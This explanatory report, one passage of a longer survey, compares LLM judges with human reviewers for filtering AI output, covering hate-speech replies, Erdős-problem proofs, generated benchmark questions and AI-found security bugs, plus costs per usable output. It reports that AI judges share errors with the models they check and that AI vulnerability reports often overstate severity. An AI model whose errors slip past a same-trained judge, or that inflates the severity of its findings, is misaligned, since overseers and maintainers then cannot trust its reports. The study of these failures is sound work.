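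The last row measures Bluesky's moderation service as a whole, which uses software to detect sexual and graphic content and human moderators for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The moderators may never have seen most of the posts the service missed, whereas the models were given every post. The models did better than the service, but the test can't show whether they would do better than a person reading the same 1,000 posts.

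The Pinterest team did make that comparison, although with slightly older models. Tian and colleagues published only differences from a single non-expert reviewer, in percentage points:

| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three non-experts | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5, prompt for few false alarms | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
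| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | +47.7 | −0.5 |

GPT-5 with the balanced prompt matched three people on F1, but it missed far fewer rule-breaking items and raised many more false alarms. That would be the better mix of errors for screening a model's own drafts, because a wrongly rejected draft is easy to replace. Tian and colleagues add that a gap remained between the models and the experts.

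Results on counter-narratives are much worse. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, had 12 open-weight models score about 1,400 replies written by people and compared the scores with those of five experts. The highest agreement was a kappa of 0.19, on whether a reply made specific and coherent arguments. No model beat random scoring at judging whether a reply could be used without editing, a judgment close to the one the operators made in 2020.

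The models are mostly from 2024, and stronger ones might do better. Four of them gave every reply the lowest score under nearly all the prompts. The best judges were more useful for ranking than for scoring. Qwen 2.5 72B's coherence scores had a kappa of only 0.17 with the experts' scores, but a rank correlation of 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order. A judge like this may sort drafts tolerably well even if its scores often differ from the experts', so the organisation should use expert verdicts to choose the cutoff score.

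Models seem to have the same weakness as non-experts when the harm isn't obvious. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that LLM judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of counselling replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge still caught over 90% of the replies the experts considered harmful.

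### What the judge isn't shown

Some errors can't be found by reading the output alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant replied that its sources didn't give a cost, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge read the answer three times without the sources and found nothing wrong, but flagged it when given the sources too.

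Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho ran three automated judges on claims that people had already checked against source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims caught and the share of sound claims not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Providing the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

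In another of the team's tests, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source when given only the most relevant 11% of the text. Giving it a wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

A judge that lacks context can also make drafts worse if the model uses its comments to revise them. In one test, a model's answers met 84% of their requirements. After the model revised them using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the requirements, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise without any comments, they met 87%.

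None of these tests involved hate speech, but the same problem would affect a counter-narrative filter that receives only the post and the reply. If a reply makes a historical claim, giving the filter the relevant passage from an NGO's report would probably help more than paying for a better model.

Judges also misread context they do have. Some of the models that Levi and colleagues tested flagged a video about a lawn-care company for drugs because its title was "grass dealer". All of them flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction.

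### Weaker results outside English

Levi and colleagues found that the models generally did worse on videos that weren't in English. Tonneau and colleagues found that detection was particularly poor in non-European languages, but it was also worse in English than in several other European languages, so more training data evidently doesn't guarantee better results.

Translating text into English before filtering it can help. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), an ordinary classifier run on translated text detected toxic language better than an LLM judge in six of seven languages with little training data. Translation may lose a slur or a local allusion, though, so an organisation still needs native speakers to check the results.

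Researchers have thoroughly tested LLM judges in few low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges in several languages. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight of those papers. An NGO working in a low-resource language can't assume that a judge validated in English will work. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing the judge and its prompt separately in each language.

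### Errors that models share

A model used as a judge may favour drafts written by a model from its own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked their own medical answers higher than other judges ranked the same answers. No physicians rated the answers, so the preference may have been deserved in some cases. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human ratings and, after allowing for differences in quality, found no family preference in the three model families it tested.

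Errors that a model shares with its automated judge are harder to rule out. If a model writes a false statistic because of something in its training, a judge with similar training may fail to flag it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to make the same mistakes, especially if they came from the same developer or were highly accurate.

Using models from different developers may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in pairs that had a reference answer. They compared the accuracy of single judges with the accuracy of a majority vote. The middle column below gives the accuracy the vote would have had if the judges' errors were independent.

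| Test | Average single judge | Majority if independent | Actual majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 general pairs | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| 300 safety pairs | 71% | 80% | 68% |

On the safety pairs, the vote was slightly less accurate than the average single judge. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the general pairs ρ was 0.56, so three judges were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4, independent ones. Errors were about as correlated among three Gemini models as among models from different companies.

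Some of these shared errors may be correct judgments marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong. In those cases, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. This matters most for accurate judges, because they make few mistakes of their own. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had a small effect in a group of weaker models, but the effect could be larger for the three frontier models.

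Adding different kinds of judge helps only sometimes. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six frontier ones, the majority vote on the safety pairs improved from 67% to 71%. In the database system, pairing GPT-4o mini with a stronger judge made the results worse. The stronger judge was right in 142 of the 154 cases where the two disagreed. A second judge helps only if it is fairly often right when the first is wrong.

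Agreement among models is a poor substitute for expert verdicts. When Alali and colleagues had models choose the more coherent of two replies, two of the models reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither got above 0.21 with the experts.

### Replacing the non-expert stage

The case for replacing non-experts with models is strong when faults are visible in the text and the models handle the language well. At Pinterest, GPT-5 matched the F1 score of a three-person majority, and the recent models in the political science tasks did better than crowd workers. Using a model also spares people from reading hateful material all day. Some crowd workers already use chatbots, so an organisation that pays for human screening may be getting a model's output anyway, without being able to choose the model or its instructions.

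The best argument for keeping human reviewers is that their mistakes vary more. Crowd workers have different biases, while a single model judge applies the same biases to every candidate. If the judge favors confident statistics, every false but confident statistic may get through, and a model trained on the accepted replies would learn to write more of them. Human reviewers don't fully solve this, since Nakamura and colleagues found that the texts that divided people also divided models. But people are less likely than a second model to have learned the same false fact from the same training data.

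*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) also argues for using human reviewers because language models judge by past language, while the meanings of words keep changing. An organisation can add a new slur to its policy in a minute, but only after someone has noticed it.

An organisation with English-language drafts should probably stop paying non-experts to read every candidate and spend some of the savings on expert labels. A few hundred expert verdicts are enough to compare several judges and set a rough threshold. The labels should come from experts because non-experts may apply a different standard, as they did in 2020.

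Experts should also keep sampling what the judge accepts and rejects. If an expert checks 300 accepted replies and finds none harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 1%, because the 95% upper limit is then about 3 divided by the sample size. Among 10,000 accepted replies, that would be 100 harmful ones.

Non-experts who speak a language should keep reviewing outputs in that language if nobody has tested the automated judge in it. They are also the right people to ask how a reply comes across to an ordinary reader, because an NGO operator may be too experienced to judge that.

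## What share of outputs survives in mathematics, test-building and security

An ordinary reader can judge how a reply to hate speech comes across, but very few people can check a proof of an open problem in mathematics. Google DeepMind faced this shortage of qualified reviewers when it set a model to work on 700 such problems at once. Projects that build tests for AI models or search software for security flaws have also published counts of how many outputs survive review. In all of them, the share that survives depends heavily on what the reviewers are asked to accept.

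### Seven hundred open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects on a website. In December 2025 the site listed 700 of them as open, which means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a published solution and not found one.

In one week, Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini model, attempted all 700 problems (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Its verifier read each answer as ordinary mathematical prose and rejected the ones that looked wrong. People reviewed the rest in two rounds.

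| Stage | Entered | Left | Pass rate | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's own verifier | 700 | 212 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematicians, mostly from other fields | 212 | 27 | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Specialists | 27 | 13 | 48.1% | 1.9% |

The mathematicians in the middle row were experts by most standards, but few of them worked on the kind of problem they were reviewing. Their job was to narrow down the answers quickly so that a handful of specialists could read the remaining ones, and Feng and colleagues accepted that this might make the mathematicians' judgments noisier. The team couldn't have read all 700 answers, so nobody knows how many of the 488 that the verifier rejected were good.

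In the paper's separate count of 200 answers, which excludes 12 ambiguous cases, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

The two sets of figures don't form a single series, because 63 answers were technically correct but the specialists' shortlist had only 27 answers. At least 36 technically correct answers had therefore dropped out earlier, probably because someone had already noticed that they answered a different question.

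Most of these misfires came from how the problems were worded. Some mathematical terms have several legitimate meanings, and nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's website uses. In other cases the website, or Erdős himself, had left out a condition, which made the problem far too easy. Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution to problem 75 as the site stated it, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in his own paper.

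Nine of the 13 good answers weren't new. Aletheia had found five of them in the literature, and it appears to have worked out the other four by itself, though people later found earlier versions. One was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another had appeared in 1981 as a passing remark by mathematicians who seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

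That leaves four answers that seem to be new, two of which solve only part of a problem. They make up 0.6% of the 700, and the team thinks none would merit a research paper on its own. The number of new answers fell from nine because people kept finding older solutions, not because anyone found a mathematical error. Searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took longer than any other part of the project.

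Correctness was also sometimes unclear. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. Four accepted a step that appealed to "standard comparison theorems", but the fifth thought it too vague, and they still disagreed after debating it. Feng and colleagues published an answer from another run instead.

### When software checks the proof

A proof checker can settle that kind of dispute. In Lean, the best known of these programs, the author writes a proof as computer code, and a small core program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof can cite a standard theorem only if someone has already proved that theorem in Lean. Only a tiny part of the research literature has been written in Lean, which Feng and colleagues give as one reason for not relying on it.

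In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers argued that having the AI write its own answers in Lean could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones. It would do much less to decide whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting. People would then start with 63 answers instead of 200 and keep 13, which would raise the pass rate from 6.5% to 21%. Kevin Barreto, who worked on the DeepMind paper, replied that he had pushed for something like this, but the team turned it down because somebody would have had to check that each problem was stated correctly in Lean.

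Lean checked the proof of Erdős Problem 728, but people had to check whether it was new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Barreto announced a proof from Harmonic's system Aristotle on January 4, 2026. After a further exchange with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced a formal proof on January 6. A member of the website's forum then searched for an earlier solution and found none. The Lean proof was hard to read, so the write-up's author used ChatGPT to turn it into ordinary mathematics. Barreto later stressed, in the paper by Feng and colleagues, that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, which Lean cannot detect.

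Searches for comparable earlier work often find some. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports figures from a community list of AI work on Erdős problems. The list has about 60 results that AI reached largely alone and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For about 25 others, roughly three in ten of the combined total, people later found such work.

Checking a formal statement takes far less reading than checking its proof. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), researchers gave an automated system two recent papers on Erdős problems and a separate file of the exact theorems to prove. The Lean version of the paper on problem 1051 runs to 8,513 lines. A reviewer who trusts Lean can skip nearly all of them and concentrate on the theorem and the definitions it uses. Fixing the theorems in advance also makes a system less likely to prove an easier theorem by mistake.

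Software can help with this check too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI to compare each Lean statement with the paper it came from. The AI could also look for a simple proof or disproof. If a theorem from a leading journal has a very short proof in Lean, the Lean version most likely states something else. People then review whatever the AI suggests.

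How much work remains for people depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and anyone who reads Lean can quickly compare that statement with its formal version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the company's model Claude completed a Lean proof in about eleven days in August 2026, with no unproved gaps. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so nobody had to check whether it was new. Research results need more care. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) covers arguments that an OpenAI model both produced and wrote in Lean, and argues that people still have to establish what each formal statement means.

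### Building tests for models

Researchers who use models to write test questions also discard most of the questions. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models fail Korean exam questions because they lack the knowledge or because they can't apply it. They had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, write new questions that need the same knowledge as existing ones but more reasoning.

GPT-5.5 then audited each question against eleven criteria. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, also tried to answer it, and the question passed only if the smaller model got it wrong. Questions that failed went back for one revision. Professional annotators, all native Korean speakers, checked a selection of the questions that passed.

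| Stage | Entered | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks, first draft | 1,964 | 294 | 15% |
| Automated checks, after one revision | 1,662 | 329 | 20% |
| Annotators, first reading | 301 | 252 | 84% |
| Annotators, after another revision | 49 | 35 | 71% |

The finished test has 287 questions, or 14.6% of the 1,964. This understates how many were good enough, because Kim and colleagues had the budget and time for annotators to review only 301 of the 623 questions that passed the automated checks. The annotators eventually accepted 95% of those 301. If the other 322 were equally good, a full review would have kept about 30% of the 1,964 (31.7% passing the checks × 95.3% accepted).

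The difficulty screen removed 333 of the 627 first drafts that met all eleven criteria, because GPT-5-nano answered them correctly. Annotators found at least one defect that the automated audit had missed in 49 of the 301 questions, most often that the question was hard to read. Revision fixed most of these but introduced new defects, which accounted for 8 of the 14 questions that the annotators finally rejected.

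*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the sounder of two experiment plans. One plan comes from a published machine learning paper, and the other is a copy into which a model has inserted a flaw, such as tuning a system on its test data. Automated checks, followed by a difficulty filter, left 1,858 pairs, but the paper doesn't say how many pairs entered the checks, so readers can't calculate the share that survived.

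People audited a sample of 210 pairs to estimate how many were valid, meaning that the inserted flaw was real and serious enough to make the plan clearly worse. A commercial annotation company recruited 83 reviewers who had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning, and they judged 100 of the pairs. Nine expert contractors, who all had doctorates or were close to finishing them, judged the other 110. Each pair had one reviewer. Across both groups, reviewers found 166 pairs valid, or 79%.

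The sample deliberately included a larger share of pairs that strong models had failed than the whole test does. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the whole test is valid, plus or minus about five percentage points. Roughly 250 of the 1,858 pairs would be faulty, and most of them are still in the test because the reviewers read only a sample.

The audit also showed that a filter that keeps the questions models get wrong tends to keep broken questions too. Reviewers judged 93% of pairs valid when the three strongest models had all solved them, but only 66% when all three had failed. A pair without a real flaw has no right answer to find, so even a good model will often "fail" it. KLEAR's small-model screen could have the same problem, although its annotators had a chance to catch such questions.

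The reviewers' verdicts depended on what they had been told. Before learning which plan contained the flaw, they chose the original in only 59% of pairs. After seeing the intended answer, they called 79% of pairs valid, including 46 of the 73 in which they had preferred the flawed plan. Some had presumably missed a real flaw and recognised it when shown it, while others may simply have accepted the answer they were given.

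### Security flaws and the people who receive the reports

In security, models now find possible flaws much faster than people can check them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It pays six outside security firms to reproduce the findings and judge whether they are real before reporting them to the maintainers. Some findings go directly to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

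| Anthropic's count on November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by the outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Maintainers had fixed 1.7% of the candidates. That figure and the 1.9% yield on the Erdős problems are low for different reasons: DeepMind's verifier and mathematicians had rejected most of the Erdős answers, while no one had yet reviewed most of the security candidates.

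The 94.2% is also a generous measure, because it includes real bugs that somebody else had already reported and others that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers the number of fixes more reliable, though fixes take a long time to arrive. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that some November totals fell because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of one another.

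Fewer security findings survive when reviewers also check the severity rating. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They agreed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical. Maintainers seem to be even stricter about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

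Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. On November 5, 2026, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent the project 45 reported vulnerabilities. The maintainers judged that 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 weren't bugs and 1 was completely wrong (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The fix proposed for the wrong one would have created the weakness the report described.

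Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability, as they claimed to. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for the lowest severity level, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

Curl's problem used to be false reports. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on Stenberg's blog, put "AI slop" at about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025, when the project received around two reports a week. Only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. By October 2026, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described AI-written reports as typically accurate but much too wordy. His *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026, mentions about ten new reports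 a day.

Better reports haven't made the maintainers' work easier. Stenberg (2026) notes in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that assessing an issue takes hours to days and that higher-quality reports take longer. A maintainer can dismiss an invented bug fairly quickly, but a plausible one needs a proper investigation even if it turns out to be harmless. The project has responded by widening its pool of reviewers. Since October 26, reports of low or medium severity go on a public page where anyone can help assess them, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Over 90% of submissions in the last few years fell below high severity.

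### Why the pass rates can't be ranked

The table puts these pipelines next to the 2020 experiment on replies to hate speech.

| Pipeline | Passed the first filter | Accepted by later reviewers | End-to-end yield | What "accepted" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to hate speech, three filters | 10% to 40% | 54% to 72% | 7% to 25% | An NGO operator would use the reply, edited if necessary |
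| Erdős problems | 212 of 700 (30%) | 13 of 212 (6%) | 1.9% | The answer is correct and fits the intended question, whether or not it is new |
| KLEAR | 623 of 1,964 (32%) | 287 of 301 reviewed (95%) | 15%, or about 30% with a full review | The question meets every criterion and defeated a small model |
| Tampered ML | Not published | 166 of 210 sampled (79%) | Unknown | The inserted flaw is real and serious |
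| Anthropic's security findings | Not published | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed (94%) | Unknown, as most await review | An outside firm judges the flaw to be real |
| Reports to curl | Not published | 5 of 45 (11%) | Unknown | Maintainers call the flaw a vulnerability |

Pass rates can vary widely with the definition of "accepted", so the table doesn't establish that security firms are more lenient than mathematicians. Of the 200 graded Erdős answers, 31.5% passed if they only had to be correct, 6.5% if they also had to answer the intended question, and 2% if they had to be new as well. Based on the curl maintainers' verdicts, the pass rate for the same 45 reports is 91% or 11%, depending on what counts as accepted.

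A pass rate also depends on which model wrote the candidates and how hard its task was. GPT-2 struggled to write coherent replies of a sentence or two, while Aletheia attempted problems that the website listed as unsolved. Models have become much better at mathematics since December 2025, so a repeat of the DeepMind project would probably have a higher yield even if the same mathematicians applied the same standards.

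The share of outputs that survives also depends on the filter's threshold, as it did with the strict and loose filters of 2020. KLEAR's automated stage would have passed more than twice as many first drafts without its difficulty screen.

The share that survives also depends on what is counted. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write three to nine candidates for each combination of source question and target difficulty. Only 32% of the candidates passed the automated stage, but 82% of the combinations had at least one that passed. Writing more candidates per combination would raise the 82% without making any candidate better. The 82% is more useful to an organisation that needs one good answer to each question, and the 32% to one that pays reviewers by the candidate.

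In a fair comparison of two filters, both receive the same candidates, and the same reviewers judge those that pass without knowing which filter passed them. The 2020 experiment came fairly close to this, except that the classifier's replies came from a separate pool.

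## What each stage costs per usable output

An organisation pays its reviewers for the candidates they reject as well as the ones they accept. The strict filter of 2020 and the operators behind it together kept about one draft in fourteen, so the cost of each finished reply included screening about fourteen drafts.

### Dividing by the pass rates

Suppose N candidates enter a stage and reviewing each one costs c. The stage costs N × c. The number of usable outputs that eventually result is N multiplied by this stage's pass rate and by the pass rate of every later stage. Dividing the first figure by the second cancels N:

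cost of stage k per usable output = cₖ / (pₖ × pₖ₊₁ × … × pₙ)

In this formula, p is a pass rate and n is the last stage. The cost of the whole pipeline is the sum of the stage costs. Pass rates from before stage k don't appear because candidates rejected earlier never reach stage k and so add nothing to its cost.

The invented filter passed 400 of 1,000 replies, and an expert accepted 240 of those. If the filter costs 5 cents per reply and the expert costs $1 per reply, the filter adds 0.05 / (0.40 × 0.60), or 21 cents, to the cost of each usable reply. The expert adds 1 / 0.60, or $1.67, for a total of $1.88. Without the filter, the expert would accept 30% of the replies, and each usable reply would cost $3.33.

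The first stage's cost per usable reply is its cost per judgment divided by the product of all the pass rates, so cheap judgments there can add up to an expensive stage. If the filter passed 4% of replies instead of 40%, and the expert still accepted 60% of those, the filter's 5 cents per judgment would become $2.08 per usable reply.

There is a quick test of whether a filter is worth its price. For each candidate in the pool, the filter costs c(filter), and the expert then reads only the share that passes. In return, the pipeline keeps only some of the usable candidates, and that share is the filter's recall. The filter lowers the cost per usable output if

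c(filter) / c(expert) < recall − pass rate

The hypothetical filter has a recall of 0.80 and a pass rate of 0.40, so it saves money if it costs less than 40 cents a reply. A filter that picks replies at random has a recall equal to its pass rate and loses money at any price. The test assumes that the expert spends as long on a filtered candidate as on an unfiltered one, which is only roughly true.

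If we treat the operators' verdicts as correct, recall exceeded the pass rate by about 6 percentage points for both the loose and the strict non-expert filters of 2020, and by 16 for the classifier. By this measure, screening a pair with non-experts would have saved money only if it cost less than about 6% of what an operator cost.

### The 2020 filters in seconds

Tekiroğlu and colleagues timed both groups. A non-expert took 35 seconds to score a pair, and each pair got two scores, so screening took 70 seconds per pair. Dividing by the pass rates gives 215 seconds for each pair that passed the loose filter and 703 seconds for each that passed the strict one. These published figures don't account for the pairs that operators then rejected. Operators accepted 54% of the pairs from the loose filter and 72% from the strict one. Dividing by those rates gives 398 and 976 seconds of non-expert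 time per finished reply.

| Route to one accepted reply | Operator seconds | Non-expert seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator writes it unaided | 480 | 0 |
| Drafts, no filter | 76 | 0 |
| Drafts, loose filter | 72 | 398 |
| Drafts, classifier | 68 | 0 |
| Drafts, strict filter | 49 | 976 |

Nearly all of the saving in operators' time came from having drafts, which cut about 400 seconds. The strict filter cut another 27 seconds but took about 16 minutes of non-expert time. The 400 is approximate because the 480-second baseline comes from the earlier CONAN project, which had different operators. Only a huge error would change the conclusion that drafts account for most of the saving.

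The strict filter takes 976 seconds (about 16 minutes) of non-expert time and saves an operator 27 seconds, so it breaks even when an operator earns 976 / 27, or about 36 times as much per hour as a non-expert. The loose filter takes 398 seconds and saves only 4, which gives a ratio of 398 / 4, or about 100. The second ratio is very uncertain because a difference of 4 seconds between two small samples could easily be chance. If the true saving were 10 seconds, the ratio would be about 40.

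On these numbers, the loose filter is never the cheapest choice. Moving from the loose filter to the strict one takes 578 more non-expert seconds and saves 23 operator seconds, a ratio of 25. Any organisation whose experts are expensive enough to justify the loose filter would therefore save more with the strict one, if it could accept the repetitive replies.

Screening would have been cheaper if pairs ruled out by the first score had skipped the second. If the reviewers' scores were independent, about 32% of pairs would have passed the first reviewer at the strict threshold, and the average pair would have needed 1.3 scores instead of two. That would lower the strict filter's break-even ratio from 36 to about 24.

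### A second reading of the operators' time

The ratios depend on whether the operators' times include time spent on discarded drafts. Tekiroğlu and colleagues define the measure as "the average time needed to obtain a proper pair", which includes it. But the non-expert times in the same table are averages per pair passed on, whether or not the pair was finally accepted, and the operators' times may also be averages over every pair they looked at. If so, the operators' times still need to be divided by the acceptance rates.

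| Filter | Operator seconds per accepted reply, as defined | Break-even pay ratio | Operator seconds, if the figures are per pair viewed | Break-even pay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | n/a | 169 | n/a |
| Loose | 72 | 100 | 133 | 11 |
| Classifier | 68 | n/a | 108 | n/a |
| Strict | 49 | 36 | 68 | 10 |

It isn't possible to tell from the numbers alone which reading is right. Under the paper's definition, an operator spent 34 to 43 seconds on each pair, including discards and edits, which is close to the 35 seconds non-experts took to give a single score. Under the other reading, the time per pair falls steadily from 76 seconds to 49 as the filters get stricter, as one would expect if better drafts need less work. The paper's own definition should probably take precedence, but an organisation copying the design would be wise to time its own experts before relying on either column.

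Drafting saves a lot of time under either reading (311 seconds per reply under the second). The choice of reading affects only the case for human filtering, which is very weak under the first and depends on the expert's wage under the second.

### What reviewers earn

Prolific requires researchers to pay participants at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12, with a platform fee on top. Paying only the minimum attracts a narrower range of people. According to research that Prolific cites, the practical minimum is about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for half-hour ones.

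Experts' rates vary far more. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a listing of vacancies for people who train and grade models, gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on December 5, with most between $35 and $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, breaks the rates down by platform. For medicine and nursing, one platform's median was $180 and another's was $37. For law, the medians ranged from $20 to $141, partly because platforms hire in different countries. These are advertised rates on a site that earns referral commissions, and they exclude what the platform charges its client.

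At the top of the market, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that civil rights attorneys were offered up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers $120. It adds that experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, so the same marketplace may supply reviewers for both the first and last stages of a pipeline.

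With non-experts at $12 an hour, the strict filter of 2020 would break even when the expert costs about $430 an hour, slightly more than the best-paid attorney. On the second reading, the figure is about $116, and plenty of doctors and lawyers cost more than that. For an expert at the $50 median, the filter loses money on both readings:

| Route to one accepted reply | Cost, times as defined | Cost, times per pair viewed |
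|---|---|---|
| Written unaided | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| No filter | $1.06 | $2.35 |
| Loose filter | $2.33 | $3.18 |
| Classifier, before running costs | $0.94 | $1.50 |
| Strict filter | $3.93 | $4.20 |

Two non-expert scores cost 23 cents per candidate at this rate, but $3.25 per accepted reply after the strict filter rejects nine in ten pairs. The $50 is an assumed wage for NGO operators, who may well earn less, and a lower wage would make the filters look even worse.

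These ratios don't carry straight over to better-paid professions. A clinician at $180 an hour has a pay ratio of 15, which would justify the strict filter on the second reading. But the non-experts' recall would be different for medical advice, and if they can't judge a drug dose, their filtering isn't worth paying for at any wage.

### Experts who have no more hours to sell

These costs apply only if an organisation can buy another hour of expert time whenever it wants one, and often it can't. Tekiroğlu and colleagues say it is difficult to reach agreements with NGOs that specialise in counter-narratives, and operators tire after a few hours of writing. If nobody else is available, the right price for an operator's time is what the organisation would pay for an extra hour, not the operator's wage.

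Using the times as defined, an NGO with ten operator hours a week can finish about 474 replies without a filter, 500 with the loose filter, 529 with the classifier and 735 with the strict filter. The strict filter adds 261 replies a week and takes about 199 hours of non-expert work, which costs $2,390 at $12 an hour. Each additional reply therefore costs about $9 in screening. Paying an operator to write one by hand would cost less, but no operator is free to do it. An NGO that badly needs the extra replies might reasonably pay for the screening.

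The argument is good, and it is stronger for mathematicians who can check a proof of an open problem, or for the volunteers who maintain curl. But there are cheaper ways to get more from the same hours. The classifier gets 56 of the 261 extra replies at almost no cost, and they are less repetitive. Better drafts also help. If operators had accepted 90% of the unfiltered drafts instead of 45%, while spending the same time on each, they would have finished about 950 replies in those ten hours, more than with any of the filters.

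Sparing an operator 27 seconds of hateful material meant that non-experts, who had no training in handling it, spent 16 minutes on such material.

### What a model charges for the same job

An LLM judge is priced per token, which is a word or part of one. Vals AI's *GPT 5.5* lists the price of that model, released in April 2026, as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, a judge that reads 2,000 tokens of policy and draft and writes a 100-token verdict would cost 1.3 cents per candidate, compared with 23 cents for the two non-experts. If the judge passed as many pairs as the 2020 classifier and operators accepted as many of them, it would cost about 5 cents per accepted reply.

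The judge's cost of five cents per accepted reply is almost half of what the classifier saved on the paper's definition, which was 8 seconds of operator time, worth 11 cents at $50 an hour. If the judge also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, its cost rises to 17 cents per accepted reply and the filter loses money. On the second reading, the saving is 61 seconds, or 85 cents, which is well above even the 17-cent cost.

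A smaller model may do the job for much less, as it did in the brand-safety test. The price of a given level of model ability has also been falling quickly, while the hourly cost of an operator has not, so automated screening that barely breaks even now is likely to save money later.

Generating the drafts is also a stage, and its cost per usable output is the cost of one draft divided by the end-to-end yield. For replies of a sentence or two, this cost is trivial even at fourteen drafts per finished reply. It matters more when each draft is a long piece of work.

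### When the expert redoes what the model got wrong

Replies to hate speech take minutes to write, but other work takes a professional a day. For work of that length, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of having an expert review a model's attempt and do the job themselves if the attempt isn't good enough. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document, and the cost figures come from a subset of 220 tasks.

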